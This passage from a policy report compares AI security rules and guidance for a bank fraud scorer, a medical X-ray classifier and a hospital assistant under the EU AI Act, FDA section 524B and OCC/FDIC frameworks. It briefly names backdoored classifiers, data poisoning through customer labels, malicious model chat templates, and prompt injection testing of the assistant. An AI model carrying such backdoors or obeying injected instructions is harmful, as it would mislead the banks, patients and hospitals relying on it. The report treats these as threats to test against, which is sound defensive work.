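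The word "appropriate" leaves much of this open to interpretation. A provider can document which attacks it considered, why it chose its tests and what they found, although it can't prove that a classifier has no backdoor. The core of that documentation would be the intake record for the base model, the data checks and the tests on altered inputs.

The Act classifies AI that scores people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with AI that assesses risk and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but it exempts systems for detecting financial fraud from the credit category. Our example fraud scorer would therefore fall outside Article 15, even though customers supply both its inputs and many of its labels. If the bank also used the score to decide who gets a loan, it would need to reconsider whether Article 15 applies.

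Medical AI is high-risk if it is a device, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment under EU device law. Software that helps diagnose patients usually needs this assessment, so the X-ray classifier probably falls under Article 15.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the start date for credit scoring from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. For medical devices, it moved the date from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028. A supplier training a classifier now should still save its data records, because it may not be able to reconstruct them in 2028.

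### Whether flexible guidance helps security or leaves gaps

A good argument for flexible guidance is that regulators can update it faster than rules as attacks change. If a regulator had required every bank in 2024 to scan downloaded models for harmful pickle files, a bank could have followed that rule and still installed one of the GGUF models with malicious chat templates that appeared in November 2026. Changing a rule can take years, while the OCC calls its framework a "living document" and plans to update it regularly.

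Detailed rules can also lead organizations to focus on whatever is easy to check. A supplier could pass the FDA's suggested fuzz test and penetration test even if its classifier contained a backdoor. Flexible guidance lets a bank spend more on securing a fraud scorer that criminals can influence than on securing a model that forecasts branch cash. It also leaves room for AI that improves security, such as better fraud detection.

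The FDIC has similar concerns about its technology examinations. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the agency asked for comments on how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from controlled experiments. The agency doesn't want to deter banks from using technology that could make them more secure.

The opposing argument is that teams neglect security work when nobody can require it. A model team under pressure to launch can postpone a backdoor test indefinitely if no rule mentions backdoors and no examiner can criticize the delay. In the British survey described earlier, nearly a third of the businesses asked about AI security had no plans for it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged bank regulators to reverse policies that limit examiners' enforcement powers, arguing that these policies leave banks more vulnerable to cyber threats.

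The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agrees that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models slowed careful deployment, and that the OCC was right to remove a framework that didn't fit. However, it objects that the agencies removed the framework for these models without replacing it. Examiners can still ask a bank how it tests and challenges its AI, but the bank has to guess what answer will satisfy them.

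The OCC's November framework partly addresses that objection for national banks, though it is still optional. It is of little use for fraud-scoring models and other traditional models.

Neither side cites a study that compares successful attacks under strict and flexible rules, so the disagreement rests mostly on judgment. A reasonable compromise could follow Section 524B, which requires manufacturers to have a plan, fix vulnerabilities and list their software, while the FDA explains the methods in guidance it can update. Bank regulators could similarly require banks to test whether outsiders can manipulate the models that could do the most harm, without prescribing the methods. Until they do, a bank that wants its fraud scorer tested for poisoning has to set that requirement itself.

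### Evidence for the three example systems

For the table, we assume that a US bank runs the fraud scorer and that a supplier sells the X-ray classifier in both the US and the EU.

| System | Binding duties | Useful guidance | Evidence to have ready | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud scorer | Bank information security guidelines; New York's regulation if the state licenses the bank | SR 26-2, plus the attacks named in the OCC framework | Threat model; log of label changes; results on trusted data for narrow groups of payments; release gate reports | Whether the bank has to test for poisoning through customers' own payments |
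| X-ray classifier | Section 524B for the supplier; HIPAA for the hospital's patient data; Article 15 in the EU from August 2028 | FDA cybersecurity guidance of 2026; FDA draft on AI devices; guidance on preapproved changes | Base model's source and hashes; bill of materials; plan for urgent fixes; fuzz, penetration, altered-scan and backdoor tests | How much backdoor testing is enough |
| Hospital assistant | HIPAA; section 524B only if the assistant is a medical device | The OCC framework's ideas on agents, though it applies only to banks | Permitted tools and values; tool-call logs; prompt injection tests with adaptive attackers; results of planted approval requests | How often an injection may succeed before the hospital has to limit the assistant further |
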